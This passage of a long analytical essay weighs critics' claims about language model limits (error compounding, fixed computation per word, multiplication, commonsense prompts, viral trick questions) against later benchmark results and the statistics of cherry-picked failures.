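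*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of the test's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

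The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the scale is also uneven, since going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

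The prediction that long tasks are hopeless is still wrong. But succeeding half the time is a low bar, and LeCun's formula is useful for estimating what happens at a higher one. If errors occurred at a constant rate and were always fatal, as the formula assumes, an agent that completed 12-hour tasks 50% of the time could reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

### A fixed amount of work per word

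In the same interview, LeCun also objected that a model does the same amount of computation for each word whether the question is easy, hard or even unanswerable, because that amount depends on the size of the network. People, by contrast, take longer over hard problems. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded more bluntly that a system which takes constant time to produce the next word "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

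Kambhampati and colleagues give an example in a footnote. A model is asked whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, and may answer only yes or no. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but may search forever if there is none, and no program can settle every such question. The model will still answer, and will take no longer on a hard case than on an easy one. In the same footnote, they respond to the objection that the model could write a chain of thought first, saying that this essentially changes the nature of the original prompt or training.

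The argument is sound for one-word answers, as it is for a mathematician given ten seconds or any computer program with a fixed deadline. But a model that writes 10,000 words before answering does roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one that answers in a single word, and it can write more when the problem is harder. LeCun acknowledged that the total computation is proportional to the length of the answer. So the argument depends almost entirely on the footnote, and on whether a model that writes out its reasoning still counts as working on its own.

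Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the contrast precise. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network with a fixed number of layers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, though their width may increase. Each gate in these circuits checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Most theorists believe that some simple-looking problems lie outside TC⁰, such as working out where five cups end up after an arbitrarily long list of swaps.

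*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, shows how intermediate steps extend what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cups problem and any other pattern-recognition task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. With a polynomial number of steps, and some small changes to the standard design, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, according to the survey, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs use the written text as the machine's memory. Each new piece of text records a step, and the model computes the current state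 from the steps recorded so far.

These theorems are about what a model could do with some setting of its parameters, and training may never find that setting. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give a number of cups or digits at which a real model must fail. They do establish that constant time per word doesn't rule out reasoning in principle, provided the model can write down intermediate steps.

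LeCun also expected that within a few years many systems would plan an answer before giving it, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. OpenAI's o1, released later the same year, works through a problem before answering, as he expected, but it does so by writing one piece of text after another, as autoregressive models do. People disagree about whether its extra training makes it a different kind of system.

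### Multiplying by fragments

Multiplication is a useful case for comparing these arguments because the circuit theorems do not rule it out. Dziri and colleagues note that all the problems they studied belong to a class that transformers can express. If a model can't multiply, the cause must be what it has learned or how reliably it works.

They represent a calculation as a graph, in which every number is a point and arrows run from the numbers that a step uses to the number it produces. For 7 × 49, the first step is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives a 3 to write and a 6 to carry. Then 7 × 4 = 28, plus the carried 6, makes 34, and joining the two parts gives 343. Larger problems have the same kinds of step, only more of them. Here is 367 × 489:

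- 367 × 9: 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then 6 × 9 + 6 = 60, write 0 and carry 6. Then 3 × 9 + 6 = 33. The row is 3,303.
- 367 × 80 = 29,360, by the same method.
- 367 × 400 = 146,800.
- The three rows add up to 179,463.

Suppose a model omits the first carry. The first row becomes 3,243 and the product 179,403, which looks convincing and is wrong only in the tens digit. A model that answers without writing out the steps has a further difficulty, because it writes the leftmost digits first. The 9 in 179,463 would be an 8 without a carry from the column to its right, so the model has to account for that carry before it writes that column's digit.

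The first and last digits of a product are easier to guess than the middle ones. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. Dziri and colleagues found that models often got these digits right when the whole answer was wrong. *Close enough?* (2026) reports a later test of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, in which accuracy fell steadily as the number of carries rose, for every problem size with enough carry-free cases to compare.

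In early 2023, Dziri and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell from near perfect on the smallest problems to near zero on the largest, which had up to five digits in each factor. The team then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on written-out steps, and when they continued training long after its scores had stopped improving, which cost $50,000 for the version without steps.

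Their explanation is that models match fragments of problems they have already seen. They counted how often the partial calculations in each test problem appeared in the training data, and the counts were significantly higher for problems the model got right. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a problem size missing from the training data, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the steps, so it probably wasn't relying on those steps.

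This is good evidence that those models had not learned a general method, but weaker evidence about why. The link with familiar fragments is only a correlation, and familiar fragments may also be easier. Dziri and colleagues also found that when a number in the working was wrong, the model had usually performed a correct operation on a number that was already wrong. They took this as a failure to put steps together, but it suggests a less damning explanation. Sinha and colleagues would call it a failure of execution, and on their account a lower error rate would fix much of it.

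### Longer numbers since 2023

Dziri and colleagues also made the stronger claim that telling a model to work step by step could not overcome the basic difficulty of producing text in sequence. Elsewhere they hedged, writing that transformers "could be inherently limited", and invited people with larger budgets to push further. Later results have gone against the stronger claim.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that, without any chain of thought, most models now get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right, but even the frontier models it tested fail at five-digit multiplication. In *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026), frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication, far beyond what models manage without a chain of thought. All the models failed to multiply 15-digit numbers but could add them, because the work in addition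 grows in proportion to the number of digits, while the work in long multiplication grows with the square of that number.

The drop between eight and 15 digits could result from errors accumulating over more steps rather than from a hard limit on the model's ability. Two eight-digit numbers require 64 one-digit products, and two 15-digit numbers require 225. If a model gets exactly half of the shorter problems right and its errors are independent, LeCun's formula predicts about 9% accuracy on the longer ones, before counting the extra additions. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that a simple measure of the work required, the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, strongly predicts accuracy.

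These tests therefore don't refute the claim that no language model will get 99% of ten-digit products right without a calculator, though the strongest models of November 2026 came out after them. But they make it unlikely that models recall whole problems, because there are far too many pairs of eight-digit numbers to memorise. A model has certainly seen every one-digit product many times, but recalling these products doesn't rule out multiplication, since children also use memorised times tables to multiply larger numbers. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it combines them by anything like the school method.

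## Hand-picked questions about everyday physical situations

Nobody has a way to generate and mark common-sense questions automatically, as a computer can with multiplication problems, so critics who thought language models lacked common sense wrote questions by hand and published the most striking mistakes. The mistakes were real, but questions chosen because one model got them wrong turned out to be a poor measure of the next model.

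### Cookies, keys and beer

For his January 2020 essay in The Gradient, Marcus wrote the beginnings of sentences and let GPT-2 finish them. LeCun had attributed GPT-2's counting mistakes to a quirk of numbers, and Marcus wanted to show that its problems went beyond counting. Given four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 put the total at "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It also lost track of objects. Alexander's *My Bet* reprints a prompt in which somebody leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". Given a prompt in which a water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, GPT-2 answered that several drops of beer remained.

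Marcus also tested GPT-2 on which languages people from different places speak. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it also answered correctly for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training text, and by his marking it got only the Spanish city of Figueres right. It answered Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. Its answers also varied between runs. When Marcus told it that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, it gave the man's language as Greek in one run, Latin in another and "Coptic Arabic" in a third. GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented in December 2019, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score.

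Marcus gave GPT-2 credit for its grammar, for staying on topic and for coping with typing errors, but objected that predicting the next word is only one part of comprehension. A reader of the trophy sentence keeps track of what is on the table, and he thought this was beyond GPT-2. He treated the model as a test of the idea, associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience. GPT-2 began with almost no built-in knowledge and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, yet what it acquired was, in his words, "superficial and unreliable". He concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

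The examples support his description of GPT-2 well. They support the advice about investment less well, because a test of one model can't show how fast the mistakes disappear as models grow.

### Grape juice and a table saw

GPT-3 appeared four months later. OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to it, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. The best-known prompt describes a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

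Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that GPT-3 learns how people use words in relation to other words, and learns nothing about the world. Phrases like "You are now dead" often follow phrases about being unable to smell something and drinking it anyway. A reader would instead start from the fact that grape juice is a drink and work out whether the mixture was safe.

Marcus and Davis (2020) published all their results separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It lists 157 tests, which came from about 80 distinct prompts that Summers-Stay mostly ran at two settings. One setting always gave GPT-3's most probable continuation, and the other added some randomness. Marcus and Davis marked 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless".

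The warning was justified, because Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard, and several were near-duplicates. They had also tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had thrown out every prompt the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. If they had thrown out as many prompts as they kept, and GPT-3 could answer all of those, including them would have raised its success rate from 45% to about 73%.

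Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. Marcus and Davis counted three variants of the cranberry story as successes, with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. With randomness turned off, GPT-3's continuation had the drinker taken to hospital in all three. But in its continuation of the grape juice version, the drinker died. It's most likely that GPT-3 had picked up how stories like this usually end and that the liquid made little difference. This supports Marcus and Davis's account of the model, and it shows why a test needs pairs of similar questions with different answers.

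Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that a better prompt would have produced a better answer. When they introduced the mixture in the grape juice story as one of several, some dangerous and some harmless, and offered two options, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They responded that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a fair complaint about a product, whose users don't already know the answer. It is a weaker argument that the model lacks the knowledge, though one correct choice between two options is weak evidence that the model has it.

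### Retesting the failures

In June 2022, Alexander gave the old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed. It still failed the keys prompt, this time putting the keys in the speaker's purse. Alexander thought the wording was partly to blame, since people who say where their keys are "now" usually mean that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys would be if someone left them on a table in a bar and went home, it answered that they were on the table in the bar.

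He then tried the six failed prompts from the magazine article on the newer model and scored it 4.5 out of 6. Days later, Davis and Marcus ran all 80 of their prompts, including those six, through the newer model (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, 2022).

| Prompt | GPT-3 as printed in 2020 | Alexander's retest | Davis and Marcus's rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | The drinker dies | Takes a sip to check the taste: right | Won't taste great but is probably fine: flawed |
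| Dining table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table: right | Turn the table sideways: right |
| Lawyer whose only clean clothing is a bathing suit | Wears it to court, and a bailiff shows the way | Wears it, but it is improper and needs excuses: half right | Wears it, and a court might allow it in hot weather: wrong |
| A present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom": wrong | "He will make you buy him a top": wrong |
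| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's: right | At the dry cleaner's: right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The cigarette falls on the floor, then a digression on cremation | Ash makes it more bitter: right | Ash gets into it: right |

Davis and Marcus counted three clear successes on the same six prompts, while Alexander counted four and a half. The counts differ partly because the continuations were different and partly because Davis and Marcus marked more strictly.

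Across all 80 prompts, successes rose from 45% in 2020 to 50% in 2022, failures fell from 45% to 40%, and flawed answers stayed at 10%. Davis and Marcus agreed that the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and kept to the subject better, but by their strict marking it had improved only slightly. Some answers had got worse. Asked how many frogs remain on a log when two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but said five in 2022. Alexander could not have found a case like that, because he tested only prompts that the older model had failed.

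### How failures fix themselves

Suppose a model passes each of 100 prompts half the time, at random. In the first test it fails about 50. If a tester retests only those 50, the model will pass about 25 of them, and the tester can announce that half the failures have been fixed, even though the model has not changed. Retesting the 50 successes as well would have shown about 25 new failures.

The size of the illusion depends on how consistent the model is. If it passes half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it again fails about 50 of 100, but most of those failures are on prompts it nearly always gets wrong. A retest will "fix" only about nine of the 50 failures, or 18%. A model that gives the same answer every time produces no illusion.

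GPT-3 was far from consistent in 2020. In Summers-Stay's second run of the dining-table prompt, it sensibly advised taking the table apart. In one run of the cigarette prompt, the butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The magazine article printed the failed run in both cases. So the original model had already succeeded once on at least two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed.

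Marcus and Davis kept only prompts that had failed in AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. GPT-3 then succeeded on 45% of its tests. Much of this apparent improvement probably came from different settings and chance, although the game's developers may also have adapted the model to tell adventure stories.

Luck can explain Alexander's second result fairly easily, since a model that passes each prompt half the time will pass at least four of six about a third of the time. His first result is harder to explain by luck. If GPT-2's true success rate on such prompts was near the 20.6% in Marcus's pilot, a model no better than GPT-2 would have passed five or more of nine only about 2% of the time. This figure is rough because the pilot used different questions, but it fits both sides' belief that GPT-3 was a real improvement on GPT-2.

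The gain between the two versions of GPT-3 is much less certain. A five-point rise could easily occur by chance in samples of this size, and the 2020 total counted most prompts twice. The comparison is also a poor test of scaling. Alexander credited the newer version's size, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which had been trained further to follow instructions.

### Has anything changed underneath?

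Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He saw "zero qualitative change" behind the better answers, because he thought the models lacked what he called cognitive models of the world. He also suggested that OpenAI might have added the published examples to its training data, though Alexander had tried near-copies of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign of that. Marcus expected to break GPT-4 within a day of getting access and offered to bet on it.

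Davis also presented a new failure, which shows that writing out the steps doesn't help much when a model accepts a false premise. He had asked the newer GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and told it to think step by step. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow takes a few hours and a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

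The cranberry prompts suggest that "zero" was too strong, though. In the 2022 rerun, the drinker tasted the bleach and spat it out, while the grape juice was probably fine. The newer version still predicted that suntan lotion would have no effect on the drink, so its knowledge remained patchy. But it distinguished a poison from a juice in otherwise identical stories, which the 2020 version had failed to do, and Marcus and Davis had said this ability was missing.

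GPT-4 then did much better. *My Bet* contains 15 of the old prompts, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all of them correctly after a short instruction to be concise. Chance and selection can't explain that score, since a model that passed each prompt half the time would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts, and one that passed each prompt 80% of the time would do so about once in 28.

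Contamination might explain GPT-4's correct answers, and commenters on the post argued about this. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's questions. Another reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third pointed out that the articles mostly reprinted GPT-3's bad answers, which would be unlikely to teach a model to give good ones. That is only partly right, because Marcus and Davis had printed corrections below their examples. In the 2020 article, they wrote that the dining table should go through the door on its side and that shops sell a mixture of cranberry and grape juice. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not revealed what GPT-4 was trained on, which left outsiders unable to explain its successes or predict its failures.

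In the same discussion, one commenter raised a good challenge to Marcus's wider position. Marcus and Davis had claimed that whole classes of problems, including physical reasoning and keeping track of objects, were hard for language models. If so, the commenter argued, someone should be able to build a benchmark from those classes that models keep failing year after year. Another commenter defended the critics' habit of looking for new failures, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence to test against. Both points are reasonable, since a new failure can show that a model still falls short of a person, but not that it does so for the same reason as its predecessor.

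### The object on the table

LeCun made a more definite prediction about physical common sense. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that nobody could make a machine intelligent purely by training it on text, because text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world. For example, everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He said that such a machine, however powerful ("your GPT 5000 or whatever it is"), is "never going to learn about this."

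This is an in-principle claim about a single fact, and the fact was poorly chosen because text does describe it. Physics textbooks explain how friction carries a box along with the truck it stands on, and when the box will slide instead. Characters in novels often bump into tables and spill the drinks. Writers also describe exceptions, such as the trick of whipping a tablecloth out from under the plates.

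GPT-3, which had learned only from text, had also shown some grasp of objects resting on other objects well before the interview. In one of the 2020 prompts, a sack of potatoes is on top of a bag of flour that somebody needs for baking. In both runs, GPT-3 wrote that the person would have to move the potatoes, although in one it then added, irrelevantly, that somebody had stolen the butter. Knowing that the potatoes are in the way is different from knowing that they would move with the flour, but both depend on understanding what it means for one thing to rest on another.

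Today's chatbots answer LeCun's own question correctly. A defender of his claim can say that this proves little, because the interview put the question and its answer on the web, where developers collect training text. That is a sound objection to the test, and a better test would use an arrangement nobody has discussed, such as a mug on a tray on a trolley that somebody pulls through a doorway. But the objection doesn't support the prediction, because a model that learned the answer from a transcript has learned it from text. The wider claim, that text leaves out a great deal of everyday physics, could still be true even though this example was wrong.

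LeCun still holds that wider view. In Gamble's 2026 interview *AI for the Real World*, he says that language models work well for coding and mathematics, which mostly involve manipulating symbols. For everyday matters that need a little common sense, he says, "they're just never going to get there". He supports this by comparing a child's visual input with a language model's training text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second. Over that time, the two eyes deliver about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A person would need some 400,000 years to read that text.

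The calculation shows that children don't need text to learn how objects behave, but it is weaker evidence that text isn't enough to learn this from. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what they saw the second before, while writers tend to leave out what hasn't changed, so a byte of visual data may carry much less new information than a byte of text. Children who are blind from birth also still learn that a cup moves with the table it sits on.

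He also offers an explanation for the models' apparent progress. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that developers train models on experts' answers to common questions, but that there are always many rarer questions they haven't covered. A model that seemed very clever can then fail on a basic question because nobody trained it on that version. Unlike the remark about GPT-5000, this explanation predicts a pattern that researchers can look for, in which models score high on familiar questions and much lower on unfamiliar ones.

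LeCun's proposed alternative, which his company AMI Labs is developing, is a world model. It predicts how a possible action would change the present state, so it can search for actions that lead to a desired result. LeCun thinks a system that tries to predict every pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could know. For example, you know that a pen balanced on your hand will fall when you let go, but not in which direction. His design therefore first learns a simplified description of the scene that leaves out the unpredictable details, then predicts how that description will change.

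### From describing actions to performing them

LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Taken literally, his claim is hard to reconcile with the lemonade prompt, a question about what happens when someone stirs a drink with a cigarette. He could reply that describing a consequence in words is much easier than acting on a prediction, which a robot tests more directly.

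According to Gamble, the dominant approach to robot control uses a model to turn what the robot observes directly into motor commands. The best training data comes from people steering robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots and skilled operators a developer has. A model trained on one robot arm also usually needs a lot of adaptation before it works on another. These limits make a robot's mistakes hard to interpret as evidence about common sense. A robot might knock over a cup because its model failed to predict the fall, or because the model had too few examples of how to move that arm.

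## Trick questions that spread online

Marcus and Davis published their prompts with the results, but most people have seen language models' mistakes in screenshots of one short question and one silly answer, which don't show how many attempts came before. The best-known examples have different causes, and researchers have since built systematic tests around several of them.

### Questions without an answer

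In June 2022 The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in which the cognitive scientist gave examples of questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 answered 13 October 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought there were no concepts behind its answers, only a vast amount of absorbed text, so it babbled when the text contained nothing relevant. He allowed that networks which could also see, hear and act might one day recognise an absurd question.

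*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributed GPT-3's answers to the prompt. GPT-3 was continuing a list of questions and answers, and in most such lists every question has an answer. When the prompt told GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", it often did.

One commenter objected that this hint provides much of the evidence needed to spot nonsense. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To become 80% sure that a particular question is nonsense, a reader has to move from odds of 1:9,999 to 4:1, which takes evidence about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If a warning has already raised the chance of nonsense to a third, evidence eight times more likely is enough. A crude cue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, might supply that. In another commenter's trial, GPT-3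 also said "yo be real" to a sensible question about President Harding's great-grandparents.

According to a later comment, ChatGPT handled all of Hofstadter's examples without the hint. It did so using only text, without the sight, hearing and action that Hofstadter had mentioned. But ChatGPT had been trained with human feedback, so its success doesn't show what scaling alone would have done. Hofstadter later changed his mind about deep learning (*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*).

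### Letters and decimal points

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which has three. The usual explanation is that a model never receives the letters. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters, and gives the model a number for each. The model can count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) lists the tokens of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", which must be a mistake, since those pieces contain four r's. "St", "raw" and "berry" would spell the word correctly. The paper reports a significant failure rate when GPT-4o counted the r's in 7,790 words.

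Tokenization only partly explains why models miscount letters. *CharBench* (2025) found that models averaged 50.3% on tasks involving single characters. Their counting accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens, which suggests that keeping count is also difficult for them. Neither problem has much to do with whether a model knows what the word means.

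Chatbots also said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. As decimals, 9.9 is larger because it equals 9.90. But 16x Eval, a vendor's blog, points out that software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, and training text contains both conventions. In *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, Singhvi looked for the source of such errors inside a model. Its accuracy peaked shortly before the final layer and then collapsed, so the model seems to have had the right answer and then lost it. Switching off 50 neurons in the final layer greatly improved its accuracy on decimals of different lengths.

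### Riddles with a changed detail

In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, calling him "my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. People posted versions which stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, and chatbots still answered that she was his mother. People also gave chatbots a river-crossing puzzle with only a farmer, a goat and a boat that holds both. Some answers sent the farmer back and forth, which is necessary only in the original puzzle, where he must also take a wolf and a cabbage across.

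Models probably make this mistake because the original riddle appears so often in training text that its usual answer remains the most likely continuation. One can check this by asking the same question about unfamiliar people and objects. If the model then answers correctly, its familiarity with the riddle caused the mistake.

In *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues avoided famous riddles and wrote a family puzzle with adjustable numbers. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They used four pairs of numbers and three styles of prompt, and ran each combination at least 30 times. They also changed the final question to check whether the models could handle the family relations and the arithmetic.

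| Final question | Answer | Results |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | M + 1 | GPT-4o 65%, Claude 3 Opus 43%, most models under 20% |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Close to 100% for most models |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Close to 100% for most models |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Close to 100% for most models |

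Changing the numbers in the question changed how often models answered correctly, although it should not have. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had one sister and four brothers, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. With 60 attempts at each version, chance can't explain the gap. On the versions that models usually got wrong, the most common answer was the number of sisters Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself, so voting, which worked well on the Tower of Hanoi, would have picked the wrong answer.

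The phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" in the paper's full title is too strong. Nezhurina and colleagues say they do not conclude that reasoning is entirely absent, and the better models usually gave correct reasoning for their correct answers. But the experiment does show that the models' reasoning was unreliable, in a way that an average score would hide.

Reasoning training helped a great deal. On a harder puzzle about cousins, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right less than 20% of the time, while OpenAI's o1-preview was right nearly every time. The smaller o1-mini, however, failed most of the cousin puzzles. o1-preview was also less consistent on a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, where its accuracy ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on a single number in the puzzle.

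### Walk or drive?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to get a car washed 50 metres away. All four said to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News. Some commenters connected it with the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a machine can tell which unstated facts matter. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, AI sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent.

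Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to models, put the question to 53 models repeatedly. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 of them gave the right answer, "drive", when asked once. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. A model's first answer could differ from most of its later ones. Perplexity's Sonar was right at first, reasoning that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, and then wrong ten times in a row. GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

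The surrounding instructions can matter more than the model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question, with the car wash 100 metres away. With one long prompt of the kind used in commercial products, the model was right in none of 20 attempts, and with another it was right in six. With only the short reasoning framework that both long prompts contained, it was right in all 100 attempts of a follow-up run. Someone who posts "Claude says walk" may therefore be telling the truth even if others can't reproduce the answer with the same model.

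### How much a screenshot proves

A genuine screenshot proves that a model failed at least once, which refutes any claim that it never makes such mistakes. It can't show how often the failure happens or whether it will still happen a month later, and it usually leaves out the exact model, the settings and any hidden instructions.

If people asked a chatbot a billion questions a day and it got only 0.01% of them wrong, it would still give 100,000 wrong answers a day, or more than one every second. A person who asked it ten questions a day would see a mistake about once in three years, but there would always be new ones to post on social media. One would therefore expect a steady supply of absurd answers from a very reliable model as well as from a poor one. Chatbots make mistakes much more often than this on some kinds of question, but it takes repeated trials to find out which.

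The five models with perfect scores in Wunderlich's test aren't necessarily fully reliable. A model that gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time would still be right all ten times in about 6% of such tests.

### Repairing the example but not the class

Once a failure is famous, the company behind the model can easily fix it by training on the correct answer or by mentioning the question in the chatbot's hidden instructions. Contamination of the training data can also fix it by accident. Neither fix necessarily helps the model with other questions of the same type.

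Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out shortly after the Alice puzzle. It solved three of the four published versions every time, and did about as well when Nezhurina and colleagues replaced Alice with Bob. They then tried a puzzle of similar difficulty that was not in their first paper. In it, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. Claude's accuracy fell sharply and again varied with the numbers in the puzzle.

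Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude on puzzles like the published one. They could not check, so they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on such puzzles. Its accuracy on the original puzzle rose from almost zero to almost 100% for most sets of numbers, but it remained poor on the new puzzle. Training on one example can therefore produce the pattern they saw in Claude, though the experiment doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude this way. Changing a name is also too weak a test, because both models passed it.

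*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025, leading chatbots also got the original "strawberry" question right but could still fail on misspelled or made-up words. These failures are screenshots selected from a few attempts to trip the models up, so they don't give an error rate.

A stricter check is to pair each question with a near-copy that has the opposite answer. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card should walk, so a model that has only learned to say "drive" will get this wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 100 such pairs in *The Model Says Walk*. Every model was more likely to assume a hidden condition that was absent than to miss one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 was right essentially every time when the condition applied, but it wrongly assumed the condition in 18% of the near-copies, compared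 with about 10% for human raters.

Models still did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The study tested only models from July 2026 or earlier, so it did not include the strongest models of November.

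Models also still fail on questions like Hofstadter's. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include plenty of numbers to calculate with, such as requests about buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and refused 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time. But the researchers had revised and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these figures don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

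### People get them wrong too

Critics blame these mistakes on the lack of a model of the world, as Marcus had for GPT-3's failures. Aaronson wrote in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

The usual reply to the critics is that people also fall for trick questions. Wunderlich had a polling company put the car wash question to 10,000 people, and 28.5% of them chose "walk". They surely knew that a car has to be at the car wash, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone lacks the knowledge. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models could usually supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the misleading task. This counts against Hofstadter's claim that there is nothing behind the answers, but it is consistent with the weaker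 claim that models don't reliably use what they know.

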